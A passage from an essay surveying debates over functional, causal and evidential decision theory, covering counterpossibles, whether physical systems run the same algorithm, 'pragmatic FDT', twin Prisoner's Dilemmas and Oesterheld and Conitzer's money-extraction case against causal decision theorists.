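| You climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, either city is better for you than Olympus, so no standard version of CDT allows climbing it. But you will certainly meet Death, so you would get $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus. FDT therefore recommends climbing.

A determined causal theorist can reply, as she does in Newcomb's problem, that anyone who dies on Olympus would have lived for ever if they had gone to Aleppo, since Death was already committed to the mountain. I find this harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who follows CDT's advice here knows beforehand that it will fail. But EDT also recommends buying the coin and climbing the mountain, so these cases count against CDT without showing that anyone needs counterpossibles. To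 show that, Soares and Levinstein rely on cases such as the termites, in which EDT recommends the wrong act.

Their treatment of another case, from Joyce, shows a drawback of FDT's choice node. You are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0. FDT can't include the natural arrow from the lesion to your decision, because it treats the decision as the output of a function on given inputs, and a lesion can't change that output any more than it can change a sum.

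Soares and Levinstein therefore have to add details to the example. In one version, everyone sometimes shoots or abstains automatically, whatever the function outputs, and the lesion affects which automatic act is more likely. The function determines the act equally often in people with and without the lesion. When it does, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends it. They grant that other additions would give other answers. A causal theorist doesn't need any additions, because a lesion can influence an act.

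### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood at all. When a mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime number, she accepts whatever follows and reaches a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes implies that the closed box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. If they work differently, FDT needs a rule for which mathematical facts the agent keeps. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, but basic arithmetic implies what her function really outputs, so her probabilities no longer follow the ordinary rules. Schwarz also wonders whether supposing a different output for one problem would change the function's outputs for other problems.

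He suggests that she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this situation". There could be agents of either kind, so this supposition is always possible. In Newcomb's problem it gives the same result as FDT, as long as she supposes that she was already that kind of agent when the Predictor studied her. If she had been the kind of agent who takes one box, the Predictor would have noticed and filled that box.

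The supposition also changes less than FDT's does, which Schwarz thinks is an advantage. He imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT tells him to have children. If he supposes only that he is the kind of man who remains childless, his father's choice stays the same, and he can avoid the misery.

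But the shorter reach is a disadvantage in the case of the two copies on different planets. If the first copy supposes that she is the kind of agent who cooperates, the second copy's disposition stays the same, unless the supposition extends back to their common template. The copies therefore defect, as they do on Spohn's account. He wouldn't mind, since he thinks defecting is rational, but the result means that the possible supposition can't simply replace the impossible one.

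Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because the Predictor predicts her actual function, so she would have to imagine the Predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one, which is again a counterpossible. They seem to have rejected it too quickly, since she could have used the other function all along, and then the Predictor would have studied that one. Sjölander makes a supposition of this kind when comparing theories. The model has one variable for what the agent would do if her theory were CDT or EDT, and another for what the Predictor would forecast. Her theory may determine the forecast completely, have no effect on it, or anything in between. This is a coherent way to find out which theory leaves an agent better off, but an agent who already has a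 theory and is standing in front of the boxes must still decide what to do.

In 2020 Jessica Taylor described two more ways to avoid impossible suppositions. She begins with a robot that learns its own source code, takes action X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken action Y. Since its code always produces X in that situation, the robot seems to be asking about a world in which the code does something it can't do.

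Her first answer is that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so it can consider conditionals such as "if I take Y, I will get at least this much", and choose by comparing them. Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching program works this way. This approach requires no impossible worlds, but the conditionals are useful only while the robot doesn't know its action. Once it knows that it takes X, every conditional beginning "if I take Y" is true, so neither the robot nor an observer who already knows the code can use them to judge whether X was a mistake. And if the robot learns too early what it will do, it is vulnerable to the same kind of spurious proof as the program with the $5 bill.

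Taylor came to prefer her second answer, that the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code and would have seen that code when it looked, so the imagined world is consistent. Her answer also gives another way to avoid Drescher's difficulty. An agent who supposes that she performs action 6 can conclude that she isn't the perfect maximizer she took herself to be, instead of concluding that action 6 is worth 7.

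The drawback is that the imagined world may differ from the real one in many other ways, since something must have led the programmers to write different code. A critic in the discussion asked what would happen to a robot that has learned, over many rounds, that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. To evaluate turning right, it must imagine a robot that has had the same experience and still turns right. Programmers might be most likely to build such a robot in a world where turning right will very probably yield 100 instead of 5. If so, turning right will look attractive for reasons that have nothing to do with the real choice. One could insist that the code differ only in this response and that everything else stay the same. But that is close to intervening on the output by hand, and someone would again have to say what else the change affects. Taylor didn't claim to have a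 finished theory, but she thought her approach had better prospects than counterpossibles because it didn't run into a contradiction.

The essay *Decisions are not about changing the world* goes further and rejects the idea that agents choose between worlds. In its account, people are automata who think of themselves as free, and what feels like making a choice is learning which possible world they live in. In Newcomb's problem, a person learns by deliberating whether they live in a possible world where they take one box and find a million or one where they take both and find a thousand.

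This view needs no impossible suppositions, and it fits the fact that one-boxers end up richer. But someone has to list the possible worlds and assign each a probability, and those choices determine the answer. If the list includes a world in which a person takes two boxes and finds the closed one full, we have to know why that world is rare, and whether it is rare for the same reason that a gum-chewer without the gene is rare. The view also provides no advice, because an agent who has not yet decided learns from it only which people do well and that she should hope to be one of them.

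There still appears to be no general theory of counterpossibles that a decision theory could use. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that no satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning existed, and in their other paper they were not sure that a general method is possible. Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem as open in 2019. FDT can give advice about Death and the termites without such a theory, because anyone who understands those stories can see which events depend on the agent's function and draw the arrows on a graph. Andy and his brother, who learned the same principles but slept differently last night, are harder to place on a graph. We need to know whether his brother computes the same function before we ask what would follow if Andy's function gave a different output.

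## 2018 to 2026: is there a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs?

In the 2020 journal version of their paper, Soares and Levinstein noted that a full statement of functional decision theory (FDT) would need a theory of algorithmic similarity as well as one of counterpossibles. The philosopher William MacAskill had already argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm, so he doubted that a theory of algorithmic similarity would have anything to describe.

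### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country. They are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 678 × 987, the ordinary calculator shows 669,186 and the foreign one shows −669,186.

If the minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator multiplies the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there write the sign in front of positive numbers, both machines run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the circuits makes one description more correct than the other, and that which algorithm each physical process runs depends on how somebody interprets its inputs and outputs.

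The same goes for a machine that simulates Andy. It produces voltages, which someone has to read as "one box" or "two boxes". Which algorithm it has run depends on that reading. According to FDT, Andy should take one box if it has run his algorithm and both if it has run a different one.

MacAskill adds that most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and that a single process usually allows many mappings. Under one of them, some part of the US economy might count as running Andy's algorithm. If so, when Andy supposes that his algorithm gives a different output, he has to suppose that the economy changes too. Defenders of FDT have to explain why Andy is right to ignore the economy when choosing between boxes.

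### From a nationality to a simulation

MacAskill also considers Predictors that don't simulate anyone. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the Predictor bases its forecast only on where Andy comes from. This is still a version of Newcomb's problem, because the forecasts need only be slightly better than chance. But the Predictor doesn't run anything like Andy's algorithm, so under FDT he should apparently take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are of this kind. If so, FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

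Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept this, as Yudkowsky had for a Predictor that uses a questionnaire. MacAskill objects that the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the Predictor works. That may be true of many one-boxers, but an intuition based only on the correlation also favours giving up gum.

MacAskill next considers two cases in between. In the first, a physical condition, such as a brain lesion, makes people more likely to take one box and also causes money to be in the closed box. FDT treats this condition like the gum-chewer's gene and recommends taking both boxes. In the second, the lesion leads to the money being there because an agent looks for the lesion and fills the box on finding it. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to say that Andy should now take one box, and asks why it should matter that the lesion has its effect through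 another agent.

A defender of FDT can reject this step, because looking for a lesion doesn't involve modeling Andy's reasoning, and neither did the questionnaire. MacAskill's second version is harder to resist. It makes the process that fills the box slightly more elaborate at each stage, until the process is a complete model of Andy's reasoning. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the start of this series and one at the end, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse its recommendation.

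Demski replied that every theory based on expected value has such points, because a tiny change can always reverse the ranking of two options of nearly equal value. In the 2009 calculation for an agent unsure which algorithm she runs, the advice changes when s, the probability that the Predictor ran hers, reaches one in a thousand, where it hardly matters which option she takes. This removes most of the strangeness if s rises gradually along the series. But halfway along, Andy may know every physical detail of the process and still not know what value to give s. If there is no fact about whether the process runs his algorithm, he has nothing to be uncertain about.

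### Rocks and walls

The dispute over what physical systems compute is older than FDT and comes from the philosophy of mind. Many philosophers have thought that having a mind is running the right program. Hilary Putnam attacked this view in 1988 with a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. If he is right, a rock runs whatever program a human mind runs. Shagrir (2012) discusses Putnam's proof alongside John Searle's similar claim that the wall behind him was implementing the word-processing program Wordstar.

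Putnam chooses the mapping after the physical process has happened. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and someone watches a rock for four minutes. Light and heat keep altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If its states in the four minutes are r1, r2, r3 and r4, we can define "A" as "r1 or r3" and "B" as "r2 or r4". The rock has then gone through A, B, A and B, as the automaton does. With a longer list of states, one could find Andy's whole deliberation in the rock, ending in "one box" or, with other definitions, in "two boxes".

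Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementing a program takes more than matching the sequence of events that happened. The system must also support the right counterfactuals, meaning that if it had been in a different state or received a different input, it would have moved to whichever state the program prescribes. A calculator used to multiply 678 × 987 would have returned 25 if someone had keyed in 5 × 5 instead. But if the rock had been a little warmer, it would have been in some fifth state, to which Putnam's definitions assign neither letter.

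This requirement is still too easy to meet for very simple automata. Chalmers showed that an object containing a clock and a dial can support all the counterfactuals for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore turned to automata whose state has many separate parts. A physical system that implements one of these must have a distinct component for each part, and the components must respond to one another and to inputs as the program specifies. Very few objects meet this condition for a nontrivial program.

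### How far the counterfactuals help

Chalmers's reply gives a decision theorist good reason to ignore rocks and walls, and probably the economy. In the discussion below a 2026 critique of FDT, one reader pointed out that on Chalmers's account the economy would have to contain something like a full simulation of a human brain to run the reader's algorithm. The reader accepted that one's choices would make a difference to such an economy.

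*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim. Once a program has a fixed input, its run is a single sequence of states, and over a limited period any open system can be mapped onto that sequence. Bishop was arguing about minds, but the point also bears on FDT, whose choice node is a computation with its inputs already fixed. If matching the sequence were enough to run that computation, a rock would count as running it too.

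A decision theorist has her own reason to require more than a match on one occasion. Suppose someone rolls a die to decide how to fill the closed box, and the roll happens to agree with Andy's choice. Nobody would advise Andy to choose as though he controlled the die. He cares whether the process that fills the box would have followed his reasoning if the problem had been different, and Chalmers's counterfactuals describe that sort of fact.

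Shagrir emphasises that one system can implement several automata at once, even on Chalmers's account. For example, a device might have two inputs and one output, each at low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If high voltage stands for 1 and the other two stand for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If low voltage stands for 0 and the other two stand for 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device computes OR. Both descriptions would hold whatever inputs the device received.

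For this device the ambiguity is harmless, because anyone who knows the voltages knows both results. It matters more to Andy, who can describe himself as running either his principles or his whole state of mind. Both descriptions may support the right counterfactuals, but they give different answers about whether his brother runs the same algorithm. Chalmers's reply therefore does not refute Hanson's objection.

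Chalmers's counterfactuals also concern different inputs, whereas those in FDT concern a different output on the same input. Chalmers can explain what makes it true that the Predictor's machine runs Andy's algorithm, but his account does not help determine what a machine running a slightly different algorithm would do if Andy's algorithm output "two boxes".

There are several ways to compare algorithms that are not identical. The weakest, according to *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025), is the one that had worried Nesov, which requires only that two programs always give the same output for the same input. A stricter standard also compares the steps, so it separates bubble sort from merge sort, which put a list in order by different methods. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says that it is still an open question when two physical processes carry out the same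 method, and that for Putnam and Searle the answer is "in the eye of the beholder".

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats an agent and its environment as functionally similar to the degree that they can be compressed together, which roughly means that one program describing both is shorter than two separate programs combined. Two exact copies score very highly, because a description of one serves for both. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the measure depends on the chosen reference machine. That choice matters little when the differences are large, but it could decide the answer for two brothers who differ only in some principles and a night's sleep.

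### The 2026 case against FDT

In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog took up MacAskill's objections in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The post calls FDT "a collection of suggestions" because applying it to almost any case requires an account of how other algorithms would differ if one's own were different. The post also argues that FDT gives no verdict even in Newcomb's problem unless the Predictor runs an exact simulation.

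The post considers and rejects some ways to supply the missing account. In one, the agent asks what she would expect to find if she learned that her algorithm outputs "one box". This is ordinary conditional probability. Suppose the Predictor checks only for a gene that is correlated with taking both boxes. Learning that she takes one box is then evidence that she lacks the gene and that the box is full, so she would take one box, which FDT is not supposed to recommend.

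The agent could instead count only the evidence her output gives about other algorithms, which would exclude a gene. Bentham's Bulldog responds with a case in which an algorithm checks people for a harmless lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. A smoker's output is then correlated with that algorithm's output, so she should give up smoking, even though smoking does her no harm. A defender of FDT will say that the checking algorithm takes the lesion as its input and doesn't use her reasoning, so no arrow runs from her output to it. That seems right, but it relies on a graph that someone has already drawn. The alternative is to measure how intrinsically similar two algorithms are, but Bentham's Bulldog sees no privileged way to do this after setting aside the correlation between the decisions and irrelevant similarities, such as a shared sense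 of humour.

The post also describes a paradox. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, my twin has been psychologically identical to me up to the moment of choice, and in fact defects. Given that, I should defect. But if I defect, we are running the same algorithm, so I should cooperate. And if I cooperate, we are running different algorithms, so I should defect.

Bentham's Bulldog anticipates the reply that I can't base my choice on my twin's if we are exact copies, and stipulates that the question is what I have most reason to do given all the facts, including those I don't know. The paradox still fails for copies whose physics is deterministic, because the facts rule out my cooperating while my twin defects. If chance can make us differ, we share an algorithm only up to the point where chance comes in, and my choice doesn't retroactively determine how much we shared.

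### Inferring one output from another

In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter wrote that the calculators run the same algorithm because knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other displays. This test is useful only for calculations that take some effort, since otherwise you would already know both answers. An agent who is still comparing her options likewise doesn't yet know the result of her own calculation.

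The commenter showed how the test would work for two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One is in a red room and is written in C. Its twin is in a blue room and is written in "c", an invented language that is C with capital and small letters exchanged. The first program supposes that it cooperates and considers the steps by which it reached that output. The steps remain valid if it exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout, so a program like it in the blue room would cooperate too. It can also prove that translating a program from C into "c" never changes its behavior, so its twin would cooperate. The same argument shows that if it defects, its twin defects, so it cooperates.

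This works without a definition of "the same algorithm", as Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 2009. The minus sign makes no difference either. If the Predictor's machine prints "two boxes" whenever Andy would say "one box", a Predictor that knows this will still fill the box correctly. MacAskill's calculators therefore seem less of a threat to FDT than his imperfect Predictors. The commenter's proof needs two programs whose text is available and a translation that provably preserves their behaviour. Andy has no such proof about his brother, only evidence. If he uses that evidence, Bentham's Bulldog will ask why he doesn't also use the evidence about the gene.

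Another commenter thought that causal graphs had hardly better foundations than graphs of logical dependencies, because Pearl's definition of an intervention already relies on causation. The complaint is fair, but causal graphs still have the practical advantage that experiments can reveal causes.

Other writers that summer tried to avoid the problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends FDT's verdicts and leaves its definition to specialists. In one of its examples, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him on arrival, when she will no longer need him. The post argues that under FDT she pays, and so survives. A commenter objected that a human driver reads her face and doesn't run her algorithm. The post's defence was that a human driver can probably predict well what a human who follows FDT will do. The commenter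 answered that under FDT the quality of the prediction is irrelevant, and all that matters is whether the driver runs the same algorithm. So two people familiar with the theory disagreed about what it recommends in one of its standard examples.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) presents FDT's advice as the result of a general resolution to do whatever one would have wanted to commit to beforehand. It concedes in a note that someone making the resolution still needs "the correct counterfactuals" when dealing with an agent who is similar but not identical to her. MacAskill's alternative avoids that need by applying causal decision theory (CDT) separately to acts, characters and rules, so that defecting can be the right act while being a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Both judgements use ordinary causes, and neither requires anyone to identify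 an algorithm.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) argues that the real disagreement is about whether an agent might be an abstract computation, or might exist in several possible worlds, and that defenders of FDT should say openly that they believe such things. But one reader of the post pointed out that the problem of similarity would remain. The reader argued that solving the problem of counterpossibles alone would yield only a "Self-FDT" that reliably cooperates with copies identical down to the source code.

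### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, proposed "pragmatic FDT". The agent looks for a correspondence between her own way of deciding and some process in the world, and acts on it only if she can check it and gain from it. This method does not define when two algorithms are the same in any absolute sense.

The correspondence is a relabelling, written φ, which pairs the inputs and outputs of one function, f, with those of another, g. The functions match if

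g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for the inputs that matter. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the keys alone and reverses the sign of the result, so that 4 on one display goes with −4 on the other. The two machines match, whatever the minus sign means to the people who use them. The relabelling can also ignore most of what the two processes do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, it need only pair cooperating with cooperating and defecting with defecting.

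An agent who follows pragmatic FDT takes four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth. This is her default.
2. She searches for relabellings that are likely to hold between her own decision process and parts of the world.
3. For each one, she finds the best way for her to respond, supposing that the matching process responds in the corresponding way. She weights the result by the probability that the relabelling holds, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT expects.
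4. If the best of these results beats the default, she acts on it. If none does, she does what CDT recommends.

For Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability that the Predictor's process matches hers and p the probability, by CDT's reckoning, that the box is full. Taking one box is worth

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000

and the default of taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.01, these come to $505,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box.

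As stated, the last step is flawed because she values one box by supposing that the forecast follows her choice and two boxes by supposing that it doesn't. Suppose she is confident that she will take one box and the Predictor is right 99.95 percent of the time. Then p is about 0.9995 and the default is worth $1,000,500, more than taking one box can ever be worth, so expecting to take one box would lead her to take two. If she used the relabelling for both options, p would make no difference to the comparison, and she would be following the 2009 rule with q in place of s.

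The second step matters most, and the post lists ways to do it, starting with the most certain. An exact copy or a faithful simulation is easy to recognise. Identical code on two machines behaves the same way unless something such as a hardware fault interferes. Different programs may produce the same outputs, as when two chess engines always pick the same move. Sometimes a small overlap is enough, as when two negotiators from the same culture respond to a low offer in the same way. When the agent can't see inside a process, she can feed it many inputs and look for one where its response differs from hers. If someone claims to be a Predictor, she can run randomised trials to find out whether the forecasts track people's decisions or only a trait correlated with them.

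### Along the series of Predictors

Pragmatic FDT changes its advice as MacAskill's Predictor grows more sophisticated, and the post's author regards this as correct.

| How the Predictor works | What pragmatic FDT recommends |
|---|---|
| It looks up the agent's nationality | Both boxes |
| It is a perceptive person with a good instinct about people | Usually both boxes |
| It simulates the agent fully | One box |
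| It simulates an agent who can tell whether she is in the simulation | One box in the simulation, both in reality |

Nothing the agent decides can alter her nationality, so there is no relabelling. A Scot who takes one box from this Predictor overestimates its insight. Scots who realise this will take both boxes and still find the million, at least until the Predictor notices. With the perceptive person there is some real connection, but instinct is usually too crude to detect a policy as subtle as "I'll take one box if you can tell that I will". With the full simulation the relabelling is obvious. In the last row the agent has become too sophisticated for the Predictor and exploits it.

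The table provides a reply to MacAskill's charge that the change is arbitrary. The advice depends on whether the forecast would change if the agent changed her way of deciding, which is sensible for her to care about. But the table also supports his other point, because pragmatic FDT usually recommends taking two boxes when the predictor is human, and most people only ever meet human predictors.

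His worry about the economy has a practical answer. There may be some mapping between Andy's brain and American trade figures, but nobody has found one that Andy could use, so he ignores the possibility. Likewise, someone who constructs Putnam's mapping for a rock after the event can't use it to work out what the rock would do if Andy chose differently.

It is less clear that the recommended tests find the right connections. Feeding inputs to a process checks the kind of counterfactual that Chalmers required, and it rules out the gene, which doesn't respond to descriptions of problems. But suppose a Predictor has a large table of how typical Scots respond to thousands of puzzles. Andy is a typical Scot, and the table gives his answer to every puzzle anyone tries, so by this test it matches him. Yet the table was built from other people's answers, and it would stay the same if Andy reasoned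 his way to an untypical answer today. To discover this, an investigator would have to change how Andy decides and see whether the forecast changes too. She can do that for future forecasts by persuading Andy before the Predictor consults its table. But the Predictor has already made the forecast Andy now faces, so he has to judge whether its process resembles his own in the right way. MacAskill asked what makes that judgement true.

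The post says that agents with different abilities to find correspondences "will legitimately decide differently". Two people with the same evidence, facing the same Predictor, could receive different advice because one of them is better at recognising her own reasoning in a machine. Some dependence of this kind is normal, since CDT also gives different advice to people with different beliefs about what causes what. But CDT assumes that one of them may be mistaken, and pragmatic FDT seems to assume this too, because the post allows that an agent may be unable to find a useful and true correspondence. What an agent should do then depends on what she can discover, although the processes that match hers exist whether or not she finds them. The method describes how to look for them but doesn't specify which of the many true correspondences would make another process's output part of her own decision.

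In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni treats algorithms as only abstractions we use to represent physical processes with inputs and outputs. On this account the decision is an event in the brain, and an agent asks what she should expect, given everything else she knows, if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to take one box. This is evidential decision theory, with the "tickle defence" to deal with the gene. This view requires no fact about which algorithm she runs, and DiGiovanni doesn't mind if "decision" turns out to be a vague concept.

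Dai replied that he had adopted the other view because it seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. An AI that knows its own source code can ask what follows if that code outputs X, but even a superintelligence could not know every physical detail of itself. Kocurek makes a similar distinction in a paper on FDT, arguing that the problem of counterpossibles arises only under a strong assumption that rarely applies to people but may apply to artificial agents. Dai admits he doesn't know how to apply his kind of theory to humans, who can't read their own code, and that this makes him somewhat suspicious of it.

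## 2021 to 2026: copies, bets and bombs as tests of the two accounts

An exact copy of a computer program that receives the same inputs almost certainly runs the same algorithm, whereas it may be unclear whether the Predictor in Newcomb's problem runs Andy's. In 2021 Carlsmith built a Prisoner's Dilemma around such copies. The agent is a deterministic program, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and it wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy, move it far away, and show both programs the same simulated room, with a whiteboard and some markers. Each program can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself. They choose at the same moment, too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time.

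Under causal decision theory (CDT), the program should keep the $1,000, because that leaves it $1,000 richer whatever the copy does. If it is 99 percent sure that the copy will keep the money, it values sending at $10,000 and keeping at $11,000. Carlsmith thinks keeping the money is crazy. Unless something malfunctions, the programs can't choose differently, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. A program that sends the money should expect to receive $1,000,000, not the $10,000 in CDT's calculation.

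Likewise, to get certain words onto the copy's whiteboard, the program only has to write them on its own. It couldn't make the two boards differ by any trick or sudden whim, even if someone offered it ten million dollars. Carlsmith concludes that the program controls what the copy writes, in the sense that matters for choosing, even though it doesn't cause the copy to write it.

A causal theorist can accept all these facts and still tell both programs to keep the money. Schwarz says that twins facing prison should each confess, while granting that pairs who stay silent get shorter sentences.

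Carlsmith then moves one of the copies into the past. Suppose the authorities copy the program on Monday and it chooses on Friday. Its state on Monday, its code and its inputs already determine what it will do. After choosing, it could find a sealed copy made on Monday, run it on the same inputs, and watch it make the same choice. Under CDT, the program compares different acts while holding the past fixed, but here the past and the code allow only one act.

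Arif Ahmed had earlier raised a similar objection about people in a deterministic world. Sandgren and Williamson responded with a modified theory, Selective CDT, which is meant to escape Ahmed's examples and still always recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, thinks it escapes the examples but doubts that it always recommends taking both boxes. Fusco defends CDT against a related dilemma from Adam Elga, partly by treating the laws of nature as predictors.

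The argument has some force even if the copies are imperfect. If one program has a blue hat and the other a red one, or the copying introduces small errors, their choices could still nearly always agree. A difference matters more if it changes how a program reasons about its choice. For example, if a light signals to the second program that the first has already chosen, the second may start to reason that the first choice is beyond its influence, and the two may no longer agree. Carlsmith also observes that the sense of control is strongest when the copy would match any whim, and weakens when the two agree only on serious choices.

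Evidential decision theory (EDT) also tells the program to send the money, because sending it is strong evidence that the copy does the same. The twin case therefore tests CDT, and someone can reject CDT's advice here without accepting that a decision is the output of a computation.

### Perhaps you are the simulation

A causal theorist can take one box in Newcomb's problem without giving up ordinary causes, and Scott Aaronson and Andrew Critch have suggested ways to do this. Suppose the Predictor makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent. The simulation must not be able to tell that it is one, or it might choose differently from the real agent. So an agent looking at the boxes should think that she may be the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the Predictor to fill the closed box or leave it empty.

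Suppose she thinks the odds are even, and that in either case she cares only about how much money the real agent gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box gains the real agent $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, it loses her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and every effect in this calculation comes after its cause. Even odds are more than she needs, since one box is better whenever the chance that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

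Carlsmith objects that this works only if the simulation cares about someone else's money. If each wants money only for herself, the simulation has nothing to gain, because the Predictor will switch it off as soon as it has chosen. Taking both boxes is then better by an expected $500 (0.5 × $1,000).

The twins are selfish in this way, so even a program that doesn't know which twin it is will end up with $1,000 more by keeping the money, whichever one it turns out to be. And if one twin has a blue hat and the other a red one, each knows which it is, which removes the uncertainty the defence depends on. The two still choose alike, provided the hats don't affect their reasoning. The defence therefore gives a CDT agent a reason to take only one box with some Predictors, but it gives the twins no reason to cooperate.

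### The person and the algorithm

Carlsmith accepts that it is strange to move another program's arm by moving one's own. Nate Soares replied that the strangeness goes away if "you" refers to every exact copy of a mind, because both bodies are then you.

Few people will ever have such a copy, but Soares thinks that most cases require much less. He distinguishes the whole person from her decision algorithm, the small part of her that settles simple choices. He imagines a weaker Predictor that cannot predict what picture she would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell that she would take one box. This Predictor has followed the reasoning that leads her to take one box, and so has run her decision algorithm without running anything like her whole mind.

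Soares illustrates how this changes the question of control with two people on opposite sides of a room. They face a game in which both do best by cooperating, and each does the same short calculation and cooperates. He says that neither controls the other, but the calculation determines what both of them do. If they instead had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, they would probably draw different pictures, because what they drew would depend on everything else about them.

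Soares therefore denies that he, as a whole person, can control the past. His decision algorithm runs at various times and places and affects what happens after each run, but it can't affect anything before its first run. One of those runs took place in the Predictor's machine, before the Predictor filled the box. On this account, each run is an ordinary event with ordinary effects, and the runs share only their result.

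Carlsmith asked whether a person controls the output of her own algorithm. Soares said that in his case it was closer to the truth to say the algorithm controls him, since he can't make taking two boxes the better choice by wanting it to be. But he allowed that when someone is still undecided between theories, far more of her is involved in the decision, so she and her algorithm are almost the same thing.

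An awkward result of this concession is that the more of a person enters into her decision, the fewer other people share the algorithm behind it. Someone who accepted Soares's view long ago has many fellow followers whose choices correlate with hers, but someone still making up her mind has few and so has less reason to cooperate. Hanson asked which part of a person is the program, and on Soares's account the answer depends partly on how settled the person's opinions are.

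### An offer that loses money

In Newcomb's problem and against a twin, an agent who follows CDT misses out on a large sum, but she can say that she could never have won it. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which she pays money when she could have walked away, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021).

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

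Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted the first box and the second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted neither. Each box holds money unless the seller predicted that box, so the first holds money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50 on average and costs $1, so the buyer should buy it.

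Whichever box she buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted her choice and left that box empty. Her average return is 0.25 × $3, or $0.75, so she loses an average of 25 cents per purchase. Under EDT and functional decision theory (FDT), she should buy neither box.

A careful causal theorist could use what she knew about herself to decline Yudkowsky's side bet, but that knowledge doesn't help her here. Whichever box she expects to buy, the other looks full, and if she expects to buy neither, both look full.

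In a second version, the buyer loses money for certain. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel the offer for 20 cents. A buyer who follows CDT knows that on Tuesday she would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents. She could have kept all her money by refusing on both days.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the forecast here is made before both days, so causal theorists can't point to a forecast made in between, as they could when an agent paid for the lawyer's contract and then paid to escape it. On Monday the buyer treats her purchase as a future event and predicts how it will turn out. On Tuesday she treats it as an intervention that carries no information about the forecast, although the only change is that the purchase is now her present act.

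### How causal theorists reply

One reply is that a rational buyer would be unpredictable. If she chose a box by tossing a fair coin, the seller would be right only half the time, and the buyer would gain 50 cents on average. But standard CDT permits tossing a coin without requiring it. The seller can also discourage it by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes at the sight of a coin. The seller doesn't have to be very accurate, either. A seller with 55 percent accuracy could offer $2.10 instead of $3. CDT would then value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, while the average return would be about 95 cents. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had won 61 percent more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

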